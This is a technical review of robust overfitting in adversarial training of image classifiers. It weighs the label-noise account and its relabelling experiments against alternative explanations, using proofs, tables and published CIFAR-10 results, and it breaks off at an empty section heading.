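The total variation distance is at least half the drop in the probability q of the labelled class, so the proof bounds that drop from below. An attack in the direction of steepest descent lowers the probability by at least ε times the slope at x, minus a correction for curvature that becomes the last term. The proof then bounds the slope at x from below, using a point x* where the probability peaks at 1 and the slope is zero. Because the probability changes by at most L per unit of distance, x is at least (1 − q(x))/L away from x*. If the slope also changes by at least σ_m per unit of distance,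 it is at least σ_m(1 − q(x))/L at x.

This last step doesn't follow from the assumptions. The theorem requires σ_m to be positive within the radius, which means the probability curves upwards there in every direction. A smooth function can't curve upwards at a peak such as x*, so x* must lie outside the radius. But the proof needs the assumption to hold all the way from x* to x, and the assumption fails near x*.

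A one-dimensional example shows that the gap matters. Let the probability of the labelled class be 0.9 + 0.1·exp(−s²/2), where s is the distance from the peak. At s = 3 the quality is 0.90 and the curvature is 0.0089. The curve's steepest slope, 0.061, can serve as L. The proof would then imply a slope of at least 0.0145 at s = 3, but the actual slope there is 0.0033.

The conclusion may still be roughly right. If two equally common classes form bell-shaped clusters of images with the same width, the probability q of the labelled class follows an S-shaped logistic curve with slope k·q(1 − q), where k depends on the spacing and width of the clusters. A small attack of radius ε lowers this probability by about εk·q(1 − q), which grows with the radius and, for high-quality images, with their ambiguity. But the curve bends downwards wherever q is above one half and never reaches a peak, so it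 violates both of the theorem's assumptions. An earlier assumption, made by Dong and colleagues in 2021, is easier to defend than the later proof. They assumed that the slope is proportional to 1 − q when q is close to 1, and checked this for a mixture of bell-shaped clusters.

### Wrong labels with nothing to memorise

Even a correct bound would not show that implicit label noise causes overfitting. In the example with 100 identical images all labelled "cat", 20 labels are wrong by the definition above, but a network can fit all of them by giving "cat" a probability of 1. This is overconfident, since the correct probability is 0.8, but "cat" is still the best prediction and there are no conflicting labels to memorise. If someone instead flipped the labels of 20 out of 100 nearly identical images, the network could fit all the labels only by finding accidental details that set those 20 apart,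 and relying on such details raises error on new images.

In the linear model of Heckel and Yilmaz, label noise adds variance because it averages to zero over possible training sets. A label that is wrong in the same way every time doesn't average out, so it adds bias and can't produce a late rise in test error through the variance term.

Implicit label noise could still lead to memorisation if attacks bring images from different classes closer together. A cat altered to look more like a dog keeps its label, as does a dog altered to look more like a cat. The network must then give different labels to images that share many of the features it relies on. It can always tell them apart in principle, because two images that start at least 50/255 apart are still at least 34/255 apart after each has moved by 8/255. But it may need details specific to each image. Ambiguous images could plausibly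 cause overfitting this way, but the theorem doesn't cover it because the total variation distance concerns one image at a time.

### Ordinary training on a fixed set of attacked images

Dong and colleagues tested whether mismatched labels are enough to cause double descent by training on fixed adversarial examples instead of regenerating them during training. They ran PGD once on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using an early-stopped robust network as the target, and kept the original labels. They then applied standard training to a WRN-28-5 on these images for 1,000 epochs, with the default settings of their long runs. Test error fell, rose and fell again. Their long runs with a perturbation radius of zero, also on 5,000 images, had shown no double descent, so the perturbations are the likely cause.

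The perturbations evidently don't have to change during training to produce a rise. The second descent also cannot be a sign that PGD was failing, as it might be in the adversarial runs, because this run used no attack once the images were ready.

The experiment does not show that experts would find the perturbed images ambiguous. PGD pushes an image away from its own class, often towards one that the network confuses with it. An image of a horse may gain faint patterns that the network associates with deer while keeping the label "horse". A second network that learns to associate those patterns with horses will misclassify some real deer, even if no person could see the patterns. One could also call this label noise, but it is a systematic false association that would occur even if the true label distribution had not changed.

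### Random noise as a control

Dong and colleagues tested whether double descent could arise simply because any perturbation makes the training images less like the test images. They added Gaussian noise once to the 5,000 training images and repeated the experiment, and no significant double descent appeared. They set the noise radius to 80/255, ten times the usual attack radius, because noise at that level reduces a classifier's accuracy about as much as an attack does.

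They explain this by the direction of the perturbation. Random noise is nearly at right angles to the directions in which label probabilities change, so it should barely affect them. A rough calculation supports this for a network's scores. Suppose a score is a randomly weighted sum of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, and the noise has a standard deviation of 80/255. An attack at 8/255 can still shift the score about 5.5 times as far as the noise typically does (the square root of 3,072, divided by ten). The attack also always shifts the score in the harmful direction, while the noise does so only about half the time.

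The argument is less convincing for the true labels, because it uses an approximation for small changes, but the noise has a standard deviation of almost a third of the full brightness range. People would probably struggle to recognise many of these tiny photographs with that much noise added. If so, the noise changed the true label distribution a great deal, and the absence of double descent would count against the theory.

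Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition* that fixed noise may also be a poor stand-in for adversarial training. They adversarially trained WRN-28-10 networks on separate halves of the CIFAR-10 training set, at radii from 0 to 20/255, and estimated variance from how much the networks' predictions differed. They mostly measured performance on clean test images. Bias rose steadily with the radius and made up most of the error. Variance rose and then fell, peaking near the smallest radius at which robust training error exceeded 2%.

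Yu and colleagues then replaced the attack with Gaussian noise. When they drew new noise for every batch, bias and variance followed the same pattern as in adversarial training. When they added noise once and kept it fixed, variance rose with the noise level and did not fall again. They concluded that changing the perturbation during training matters for this pattern, but that the perturbation need not be adapted to the network.

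This does not contradict the experiments of Dong and colleagues, who plotted error against training time and found that fixed perturbations were enough for double descent if an attack had produced them. But it suggests a control they did not report, a long run with new Gaussian noise in every batch. If test error rose and fell again in that run, the direction of the perturbation would not be essential to double descent, and the label-noise account would lose much of the support it gets from the fixed-noise experiment.

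### Bias, variance and the late rise

Yu and colleagues' measurements also help separate random noise from a consistent mismatch. Networks stopped at epoch 100 had lower variance and slightly higher bias than fully trained ones, and at small radii their total error was also lower. Later training therefore adds variance on clean images, even though bias makes up most of the total error.

Overfitting to randomly wrong labels would add variance in this way, but overfitting to labels that are all wrong in the same direction would not. If implicit label noise causes the late rise, it probably does so through conflicts between similar images rather than through the overconfidence that the theorem describes. This inference is tentative because error under attack may divide differently between bias and variance.

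A theory in which label noise keeps growing with the radius can accommodate both the rise in variance and its fall at large radii, because a network that can no longer fit the attacked images cannot memorise their labels either. Dong and colleagues set this work aside as a different kind of double descent, plotted against the radius and more closely related to the trade-off between robustness and accuracy on clean images.

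### Radius and image quality

In the long runs, double descent became more severe as the perturbation radius grew and as image quality fell. The theorem predicts this direction, but so do other explanations. For example, a larger radius makes the training images harder to fit, whether or not it adds label noise.

The link with quality has a similar problem, because the quality scores came from trained networks rather than people. A low score can mean that an image is ambiguous or just unusual, such as a clearly recognisable cat photographed from below. A network may have to memorise an unusual image even when its label is correct. Selecting training images by how much human annotators disagree about them would be a better test, because the theory is about ambiguity rather than difficulty for a network.

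Extra PGD steps made little difference in the long runs. Dong and colleagues argue that this is because the extra steps only slightly lower the true probability of the correct class, and so add little label noise. But the extra steps also make the images only slightly harder to classify, so difficulty explains the result just as well as label noise does.

### Replacing the copied labels

The relabelling experiments are a more direct test, because they change the labels while keeping the attack and the images. Dong and colleagues first train a network in the usual way. For each attacked training image, they convert that network's logits z into probabilities and mix these with the copied label:

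$$p_{\text{new}} = \lambda\,\mathrm{softmax}(z/T) + (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{copied}}$$

The softmax function turns the network's logits into class probabilities. A higher temperature T spreads the probability more evenly across classes. The interpolation ratio λ sets how much weight these probabilities get in the labels used to train a new network.

Suppose the first network gives the attacked cat probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%. A temperature of 1.5 changes them to about 78%, 16% and 6%. Their distance from the true 80%, 15% and 5% is 0.02, compared with 0.20 for a label that gives "cat" 100%. Mixing in the copied label is mainly useful for images that the first network gets wrong. Dong and colleagues prove that, for every image the network classifies correctly, some temperature makes the network's probabilities at least as accurate as the copied label. They also prove that, for misclassified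 images, mixing at some ratio λ improves on the network's probabilities if the true class has a probability of at least one half.

These proofs use the true probabilities, which are unknown for real images. To choose T and λ in practice, Dong and colleagues attack a held-out validation set and look for the values that minimise the average of −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct class. On average, this loss is lowest when the assigned probabilities match the true ones. Validation images have no copied training labels, so they use the predictions of an overfitted network instead.

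The method applies one temperature and one ratio to the whole dataset, although each image has its own best values. To check whether this was reasonable, Dong and colleagues blended pairs of CIFAR-10 images from different classes in known proportions and treated those proportions as the true label. The best temperatures for individual images lay mostly between 0.5 and 1.5, and the best ratios for misclassified images between 0.5 and 0.7. A single pair of values is therefore a fair approximation for blended images, though attacked images may vary more.

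The table gives results for a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255. Robust accuracy is 100% minus robust error. The middle rows use self-distillation, a similar method with T fixed at 2 and λ at 0.5.

| Dataset | Labels | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, final | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Copied | 47.35% | 41.42% | 5.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | Self-distillation | 48.76% | 46.33% | 2.43 |
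| CIFAR-10 | Fitted T and λ | 49.05% | 48.80% | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | Copied | 24.79% | 19.75% | 5.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | Self-distillation | 25.77% | 23.58% | 2.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fitted T and λ | 26.36% | 26.24% | 0.12 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Copied | 17.20% | 15.40% | 1.80 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Self-distillation | 17.86% | 17.18% | 0.68 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Fitted T and λ | 18.29% | 18.39% | −0.10 |

On CIFAR-10, the fitted temperature of 1.47 and ratio of 0.8 nearly eliminated robust overfitting and improved the best checkpoint by 1.7 points. Overfitting also stayed small under attacks that don't use gradients. The drop from the best checkpoint to the last was 0.06 points under Square Attack and 0.20 under RayS, compared with more than four points under each for copied labels. The drop was at most half a point for TRADES, for training with a one-step attack and for three other networks.

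Relabelling also removed most of the trade-off between robustness and accuracy on clean images. With copied labels, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 82.67% at the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy and 84.91% at the final one. With fitted labels, the figures were 84.26% and 84.47%.

Dong and colleagues also tried other values of T and λ, and robust overfitting was mildest near the values selected on the validation set. If only lowering the labels' confidence mattered, there would be no obvious reason for the best values to match those that give the most accurate predictions of validation labels.

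### Softer labels and better labels

Soft labels, which spread probability over several classes, can correct mistakes, but they also have two other effects that could each reduce overfitting even if the copied labels were correct. First, when a label puts all its probability on one class, a network can keep lowering its loss by making its logits larger. With a soft label, the loss is lowest at finite logits, so training is less likely to keep changing the weights once the network has fitted the data. Second, soft labels from an earlier network pass on what that network learned about which classes resemble each other.

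*Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of using a trained network's outputs. It presented this self-distillation as a way to smooth the logits rather than as a cure for label noise, and combined it with smoothing the weights by averaging them over training. The combination raised robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03 points and standard accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68 points across several datasets and training methods. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tested their networks with adversarial examples made against other networks, to rule out that the method had merely hidden the gradients from the attack.

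The self-distillation rows in the table use Chen and colleagues' suggested settings without weight averaging. On CIFAR-10, the self-distillation labels removed more than half of the drop, and the fitted values removed most of the rest. Weight averaging seems less able to prevent a late rise. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reports that averaging made a WRN-28-10 more robust, but the averaged network still overfitted after the learning rate changed.

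*Soften to Defend* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compares three kinds of label in adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which helps to separate the effect of softer labels from that of more accurate ones. Hard labels, which put all the probability on one class, led to a large gap between robust training and test accuracy. Labels that gave some probability equally to every class reduced the gap only slightly, while labels based on the network's own predictions closed most of it. The size of the gap therefore depends on which other classes receive probability, not just on whether it is spread.

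In the method of Li and colleagues, the network generates its own labels during training, so no other network has to be trained first. At each stage, they combine its predictions for the clean and attacked versions of an image, average the result with predictions from earlier in the run, and mix in the hard label. Averaging over time could itself stabilise training, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of label accuracy. They report robust accuracy of up to 56.4% and a gap of 0.4% between training and test accuracy. They don't specify in the introduction which attack the 56.4% figure refers to, so it isn't directly comparable with the AutoAttack results above.

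They also looked for signs that the network was memorising noisy labels. During adversarial training of a ResNet-18, the size of the gradient with respect to the weights stayed nearly constant until the first cut in the learning rate. It then grew unevenly until the end of the run, while the gap between training and test accuracy widened. Other researchers had seen similar growth in ordinary training with noisy labels when networks started to memorise them.

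This resemblance is suggestive, but the growth began when the learning rate fell, and a lower learning rate can itself lead the weights into regions of higher curvature, where gradients change more. Li and colleagues also estimated how much label information the weights contained, and the estimate rose over the same period. However, it was based on an upper bound that also includes information about the images, so it could rise in the same way if the network memorised unusual images with correct labels.

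Wu, Wang and Chen (2024), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, also blame hard labels for robust overfitting, but describe the problem as overconfidence. They observed that more robust networks tend to give smoother probabilities that better match how often they are right, and designed their training labels to encourage this. Their explanation does not depend on how experts would label an attacked image. It leads to much the same remedy as the label-noise account, so the remedy's success is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

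Several methods reduce robust overfitting without changing any labels. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* lists data augmentation, additional training images and adversarial weight perturbation, which trains the network to tolerate small harmful changes to its weights. Li and Spratling (2022) reduced robust overfitting by penalising the gradients of the loss. Labels may still play a role, since these methods may make it harder for a network to memorise label noise. But if many different interventions reduce robust overfitting, the success of any one is limited evidence that it removed the original cause.

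### What happens when the rise disappears

Relabelling gives good evidence that the labels contribute to robust overfitting. With the same images, attack and learning-rate schedule, better labels nearly eliminated the rise in robust error, while uniformly softened labels did not. Relabelling provides no comparable evidence about the second descent. Over a short run, removing the cause of the rise would leave a curve without a rise, whether robust error would otherwise have kept rising, levelled off or eventually fallen again.

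In the seven-feature example from ordinary training, total error falls again after its rise only if the slow feature contains a useful signal. Setting all the noise to zero removes the rise whether or not that signal is present. The fast features are almost fully learned by time 5. After that, the error without noise falls from 0.36 to 0.05 by time 100 if the slow feature is useful, and stays near zero if it isn't.

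A long run with fitted labels could therefore show whether the model has anything useful left to learn, without a rise in robust error to obscure it. Most of the relabelling runs stopped at epoch 160, so slow features would have had little time to develop. A run of 1,000 epochs at a constant learning rate would give them more. If robust error under AutoAttack kept falling long after epoch 160, a second descent with copied labels would be more plausible. If it levelled off early, the late fall reported in the original long runs would need a different explanation.

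## Explanations of robust overfitting that do not need label noise

Robust error can rise late in training even when every label is correct and no attack changes an input's true class. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, showed this for linear models, which are simple enough that the result of very long training can be calculated.

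### A linear model without noise

In their regression model, each input x consists of d independent Gaussian numbers. The response is a weighted sum of these numbers with no noise, and the true weights θ* have length 1. When the number of training examples n is smaller than d, many sets of weights fit the training data exactly. Gradient descent from zero converges to the shortest of them, which is the projection of θ* onto the span of the training inputs. The learned weights therefore have no component orthogonal to that span.

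At test time, an attacker may add any perturbation of length up to ε at right angles to θ*. Donhauser and colleagues call such perturbations consistent, because they leave the true response unchanged. The attacker can exploit only the part of the learned weights that is at right angles to θ*. If P is the squared length of that part, the attack shifts the prediction by up to ε√P in whichever direction increases the error. Squaring the result and averaging over inputs gives the robust risk

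$$R_\varepsilon = R + \varepsilon^2 P + \varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{\pi}\,P R}$$

where R is the mean squared error without an attack.

Donhauser and colleagues calculated R and P for ridge regression, which penalises the squared length of the weights, and treated it as a stand-in for early stopping. The formula for the robust risk also applies to gradient descent itself. With very small steps, the gap between the learned and true weights shrinks by a factor of exp(−st) after time t, in a direction where the training inputs have variance s. With a bar for the average over directions, this gives

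$$R=\overline{e^{-2st}}, \qquad P=\overline{e^{-2st}}-\big(\overline{e^{-st}}\big)^2$$

If there are four times as many dimensions as examples, s is zero in three quarters of the directions and between about 1 and 9 in the rest. With their value of 0.4 for ε, the risks are:

| Training time | R (no attack) | P | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
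| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Limit | 0.75 | 0.19 | 1.02 |

The error without an attack falls throughout training, but the robust risk falls, rises and then levels off. Early in training, the model gains more from learning the true direction than it loses by picking up weights at right angles to it. Later, it loses more than it gains. The best ridge penalty gives a robust risk of 0.955, slightly lower than the risk at the best stopping time.

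The effect is small here, since even the best stopping time improves by only 4% on a model that always predicts zero, which has a robust risk of 1. Stopping early helps partly because the model learns very little from so few examples. With twice as many dimensions as examples, the robust risk is 0.77 in the limit and 0.75 with the best ridge penalty.

### Adversarial training with correct labels

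The regression model trains on clean inputs, so Donhauser and colleagues used a linear classifier to study adversarial training. The true class depends only on the sign of the first coordinate, and the attacker may change every coordinate by up to 0.1. About 8% of inputs have a first coordinate within 0.1 of zero, so an ordinary attack can push them across the true boundary and make their copied labels wrong.

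A consistent attack does not change the first coordinate, so every label stays correct. Donhauser and colleagues trained classifiers against both kinds of attack and got similar robust errors. In both cases, a ridge penalty gave a lower robust error than fitting the training set as completely as possible. Robust overfitting therefore does not need label noise, at least in this model.

They also followed gradient descent for 500,000 steps, with ordinary attacks on 1,000 examples of 8,000 dimensions each. Robust error was clearly lower at an earlier point than at the end, and it kept rising after the classifier had correctly classified every attacked training example. By analogy with double descent, robust error would instead peak near that point and then fall.

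Donhauser and colleagues conjecture that the cause is related to the margin, which measures how far an example is on the correct side of the boundary. Very long training maximises the smallest margin among the attacked training examples. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the training inputs are almost at right angles to each other, so raising every margin means adding a little of every input to the weights. This spreads small weights over many irrelevant coordinates, and an attacker who can change every coordinate can exploit all of them at once. Earlier training mainly raises the average margin, which needs fewer weights on irrelevant coordinates. Their simulations support this conjecture.

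They then flipped some of the training labels. With enough wrong labels, no classifier could fit the whole attacked training set, and the robust error of fully trained classifiers fell. Label noise can therefore also reduce robust overfitting, by making a complete fit impossible. A well-chosen ridge penalty still did better, and they do not recommend adding wrong labels.

There is less evidence from neural networks. Donhauser and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to tell handwritten 1s from 3s. They first trained three test networks and discarded every image that any of them needed more than 100 epochs to fit, which should have removed most mislabelled and ambiguous digits. Robust accuracy was still higher with early stopping than at the end of training. These networks are far simpler than the ones in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

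### What a worse limit means for a long run

If long training produces a network that is less robust than it was earlier in training, robust error can still fall a second time before the end. It might drop below its first minimum for a while, but it would eventually have to rise again. The linear results are therefore compatible with double descent, but they are evidence against the advice to train for as long as possible.

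Even after 1,000 epochs, a network may also be too far from the limit for it to matter. With a constant step size, gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin solution at a rate of roughly one over the logarithm of the number of steps. To get closer to it, Donhauser and colleagues doubled the step size every 30,000 steps until step 300,000, whereas adversarial training usually lowers the learning rate.

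Consistent attacks would also make a good test for deep networks. Researchers could generate images whose class depends on a few known features and bar the attacker from changing those features. Under the label-noise account, robust error should then not rise late in training. If it rose anyway, label noise would not be necessary for robust overfitting, and training longer would show whether a second descent can follow a rise with another cause.

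### Interpolating noisy measurements

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, prove a limit on the adversarial robustness of any method, linear or not, that fits its training data closely. The result depends on noise in the training responses, so it is only a partial alternative to the label-noise account.

They assume that each response Yᵢ equals a smooth function of d features plus random noise ξᵢ, and that the fitted function passes within δ of every response. For the best such method and the hardest smooth function, the squared error under attack is of the order

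$$r^{2\min(1,\beta)} + n^{-\frac{2\beta}{2\beta+d}} + \int \mathbb{E}\max_{i:\,\|X_i-x\|\le r}\big(|\xi_i|-\delta\big)_+^2\,dx$$

Here r is the attack radius and β measures how smooth the true function is. The first term is the error that an attack causes for any method, the second is the error from learning from only n examples, and the third is the error that interpolation adds. A function that passes through noisy points has a spike at each of them, and an attacker can move a test input onto the tallest spike within distance r.

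More training data put more spikes within reach of an attack, so a method that interpolates can become less robust. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. In one simulation with an attack radius of 0.1, increasing the training set from 80 to 300 examples raised an interpolating method's error under attack from 1.23 to 2.25, while a smoother method's error fell from 0.19 to 0.12.

They also trained a neural network to predict the fuel economy of cars from the Auto MPG dataset, repeating the experiment on 100 random splits of 300 training cars and 92 test cars. The network had three hidden layers and trained on clean data for 1,000 epochs. With two features, weight and horsepower, the median test error without an attack rose from a minimum of 0.595 at epoch 30 to 0.681 at the end, an increase of 14%. Under an attack of radius 0.1, it rose from a minimum of 1.31 at epoch 20 to 3.04.

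The attack did less damage with all seven features. The theory can explain this, because interpolation becomes seriously harmful at a radius of order n^(−1/d). For n = 300 cars, this radius is about 0.06 with d = 2 features and 0.44 with d = 7, and the attack radius of 0.1 lies between the two.

Training images from different CIFAR-10 classes are much further apart than 8/255, so an attack of that size is very unlikely to move a test image onto one with a different label. The theorem shows that interpolation can be harmful, but its mechanism probably doesn't cause robust overfitting on CIFAR-10.

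The theorem implies that if a network keeps fitting noisy responses closely, its error under attack stays high however long training lasts. It concerns only the fit, so it doesn't describe how the error reaches that level during training. Repeating the fuel-economy experiment with simulated, noise-free responses would separate explanations that need label noise from those that don't. The third term would vanish, and any remaining rise in error would have to come from something like the effect in the noise-free linear model.

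### Features shared between classes

Other accounts of robust overfitting start from what image networks learn late in training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* examines features that help to recognise more than one class, such as wheels for cars and trucks. To measure how much a network relies on these features, the researchers used its last layer, where each feature contributes to the score of each class. For each class, they averaged these contributions over attacked test images. They then calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of classes, which is high when the same features support both, and added up the positive values.

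By this measure, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs increased its reliance on shared features between epoch 70 and epoch 108, when it was most robust, but that reliance had dropped considerably by epoch 200. Heat maps of the image regions behind some predictions suggest the same change. For one car, the best checkpoint used the whole vehicle, including the wheels, while the final one relied mainly on the roof and misclassified the attacked image.

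The researchers blame the hard labels. A wheel raises the scores for both "car" and "truck", so a network that relies on wheels cannot make its loss on car images very small. Suppose that wheels raise both scores equally and the other features put "car" ahead by 2 logits. The probability of "car" then cannot exceed e²/(e² + 1), or 88%, however strongly the network responds to wheels. To lower the loss further, the network has to rely on features that only cars have.

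This example explains why wheels stop being useful to the trainer, but not why the network would stop using them. A stronger response to wheels still helps a little, because it rules out the other eight classes. Something else, such as weight decay or attacks that exploit the shared feature, has to reduce the weights. The paper argues from a simplified data model that a larger perturbation radius makes a network more likely to drop shared features. In its experiments, the difference between the best and final checkpoints also depended on the radius.

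Soft labels from another network nearly eliminated the difference between checkpoints. The label-noise and shared-feature accounts both predict this, but for different reasons. Under the shared-feature account, even a correct hard label can do harm because it doesn't reflect the resemblance between classes such as cars and trucks.

The account does not predict a second descent, because nothing in it would restore the shared features while the labels stay hard. Robust error should therefore stay high even after thousands of epochs. Researchers could test the account by measuring reliance on shared features throughout a run that shows a second descent. If the account is right, reliance should recover as robust error falls. To distinguish this explanation from label noise, they could keep the copied labels and add a penalty that preserves shared features. If the penalty removed the rise in robust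 error, then preventing the rise would not require correcting the labels.

### Memorising the attacker's features

*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* describes adversarial training as a game between the trainer, which updates the weights, and the attacker, which changes the images. At a high learning rate they are balanced because the trainer cannot memorise the patterns the attacker adds. Cutting the rate upsets this balance by letting the trainer fit finer details.

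Suppose that an attack adds faint cat-like patterns to a photograph of a dog, and the network classifies it as a cat. After the learning-rate cut, the network memorises that this image is a dog, and so learns to associate those patterns with dogs. An attacker can then strengthen the cat-like patterns already present in a photograph of a real cat to push the prediction towards "dog".

The researchers first checked that attacked images contain useful patterns from the wrong class. They took attacked training images that the network had misclassified, relabeled them with the class it had predicted, and continued with ordinary training. The network reached more than 55% accuracy on clean test images with their true labels. With random labels instead, accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of guessing.

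They then looked for memorisation. Without a cut in the learning rate, later checkpoints correctly classified fewer than 25% of the training examples that had previously been misclassified. After a cut, they correctly classified most of them. The pattern of test errors also changed as the account predicts. If the network had often mistaken perturbed images of dogs for cats on the training set before the cut, it became more likely to mistake perturbed images of cats for dogs on the test set afterwards. This correlation was close to zero without a cut.

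The paper reports two 1,000-epoch runs, both with weight decay. At a constant learning rate, robust accuracy stayed roughly level and robust overfitting did not appear. In an earlier experiment by Dong and colleagues, with the same constant rate but no weight decay, robust error rose and then fell. Weight decay may therefore prevent the rise as long as the learning rate stays high, and without that rise there would be no second descent.

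The other run used the standard schedule, so it is close to a direct extension of the 2020 experiment. Its robust training error had fallen to 5.3% by epoch 1,000. The paper describes a sharp decline in robust test accuracy and mentions no recovery. This counts against the claim that robust test error in the 2020 experiment would soon have fallen again with more training. It does not rule out a much later fall in test error, because the network had only just come close to fitting its adversarial training examples.

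The paper rejects double descent and label noise as explanations because they "cannot explain why only AT [adversarial training] overfits" while standard training hardly does. That objection is weak against Dong and colleagues' argument that the attack itself creates the noise. The two accounts are also more similar than they seem, since the false associations that the network memorises could be called label noise.

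One of its experiments is some evidence against the label-noise account. After the learning-rate cut, the researchers increased the attack radius from 8/255 to between 10/255 and 16/255. A larger radius should add label noise and so worsen robust overfitting, but the overfitting became milder. They attribute this to the stronger attacker restoring the balance. The result is not decisive, because the label-noise account could still hold if the network can no longer fit the noisier labels.

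A better test would be to have a panel of people label the attacked training images, then train the network on the resulting label probabilities. If robust error rises because the original labels don't match the true label distribution, the rise should disappear. If it rises because the network is memorising patterns that people can't see, the panel would mostly confirm the original labels and the rise would remain.

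On this account, robust error after thousands of epochs should stay level at a high learning rate and stay raised at a low one. The account includes no mechanism by which the network unlearns its false associations, so it cannot explain the second descents that Dong and colleagues reported. Long training can still help, however, once the game is rebalanced. The paper's own method pulls the network's predictions towards those of its averaged weights and cuts the learning rate by less. Combined with an augmentation that pastes patches of one image into another, it reduced robust error under AutoAttack from 49.8% after 200 epochs to 48.7% after 500. Weight averaging with the same augmentation improved by only 0.1 points.

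### Images that become easy to fit

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, asked which training images cause robust overfitting. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and removed images according to their loss. Robust overfitting remained when they removed images with a large loss at epoch 100, but disappeared when they removed, throughout training, images with a small loss. Most of the effect came from images whose loss became small only after the first cut in the learning rate.

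There are many such images. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) reports that, after the first cut, the share of training images with a loss below 0.5 grew to more than 40%. A loss of 0.5 means the network gives the correct class a probability of about 61% despite the attack.

Yu and colleagues conclude that these images cause the problem because the attack on them has become too weak. They tested two remedies for images with a loss below 1.5. Loss scaling multiplies the loss of each such image until it reaches 1.5. Weight perturbation shifts the network's weights during training in a direction that makes these images harder. The table gives robust error for a ResNet-18 at a radius of 8/255:

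| Method | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, final | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 47.7% | 55.6% | 52.0% | 57.9% |
| Loss scaling | 43.1% | 43.1% | 71.9% | 73.1% |
| Weight perturbation | 41.5% | 42.4% | 49.3% | 49.7% |

Loss scaling makes the network much less robust to AutoAttack than ordinary training does, even though it seems to remove robust overfitting and improve the network under PGD. A curve measured only with PGD can therefore be misleading. The benefits of weight perturbation appear under both attacks.

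The removal experiments are weaker evidence about the cause than they seem. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of only 22% for the correct class, so the threshold includes images that the network has barely begun to fit. If training drops or disturbs every image once the network starts to fit it, the network can't fit its training set closely, and overfitting of any kind becomes difficult.

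The results don't exclude label noise either. An image with a partly wrong label would have a large loss at first and a small one after the network memorised it, just like the images that mattered most. Robust overfitting still occurred after large-loss images were removed, which is some evidence that the hardest images aren't the only cause, but implicit label noise could affect every image.

To distinguish between the accounts, researchers could correct the labels only of images whose loss falls after the cut, then let the network fit the new labels closely. The rise in robust error should shrink if wrong labels cause it, and remain if fitting weakly attacked images is harmful in itself. The small-loss account does not cover training for thousands of epochs, but the obvious extension is that robust error rises while more images become easy and levels off when few hard ones are left.

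### When fitting everything does no harm

In some settings, a network can fit its whole attacked training set and remain robust on new data, which is called benign overfitting. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* that this can happen in a simplified vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how much attention to give each one.

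In their data model, one patch of each image contains a signal, which is one of two fixed vectors of length ‖μ‖ depending on the class. The other patches contain random noise at right angles to both signals, with standard deviation σ. The labels are always correct. The attacker may change each patch by a vector of length up to τ. Their bound on robust test error after training simplifies to

$$\text{robust test error} \;\le\; \exp\!\Big(-C\,\frac{(\|\mu\|-\tau)^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

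where C is a constant. The numerator measures how much of the signal is left after the attack. If that is large compared with the noise, the network still memorises noise in its training images, but this barely affects new images because their noise points in unrelated directions.

The theorem has demanding conditions. The signal must be strong enough, given the number N of training images, that N‖μ‖²/(σ²d) exceeds a constant, where d is the dimension of a patch. For attacks close to the strength of the signal, the requirement is much stricter, and the attention weights hardly change from their initial values. The dimension d must also grow at least as fast as N². Asymptotic conditions like this leave out constants, but for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, N² is 2.5 billion, about 800,000 times the 3,072 pixel values in a whole image.

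The result therefore doesn't contradict the linear models of Donhauser and colleagues, in which the dimension grows only in proportion to the number of examples. Zhang and colleagues report that their experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet agree with their theory. But overfitting is not benign in the standard CIFAR-10 experiment, where a network can fit about 95% of its attacked training images and still misclassify more than half of the attacked test images.

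The bound applies at a training time chosen so that robust training loss reaches a small target. It guarantees low robust error at that point but does not constrain the error before then, which could fall steadily or rise and fall again. This is the only one of these accounts in which robust error must end up low after a nearly complete fit, so it is the most compatible with a second descent.

The same data model could help separate the effects of label noise from those of weak signal. Starting from conditions under which overfitting is benign, researchers could weaken the signal while keeping every label correct and the attack too weak to change the class. In a second series of runs, they could keep the signal strong and flip some labels. If robust error rose late in training in both series, training longer would show whether the two causes lead to different error curves afterwards.

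## What the evidence implies about model size and data

In the 1,000-epoch runs, small networks kept improving, medium ones got worse, and only large ones got worse and then recovered, so the best time to stop depends on the network's size. Small networks should train to the end and medium ones should stop early. For large networks, the best time to stop depends on whether the second descent falls below the first minimum.

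The boundaries between these kinds of network also depend on the number of training images, the perturbation radius and the learning-rate schedule, so nobody can reliably tell in advance which kind they have. Measuring robust error on held-out images during training and saving the best checkpoint is easier, and it works for a network of any size.

### Network size and stopping time

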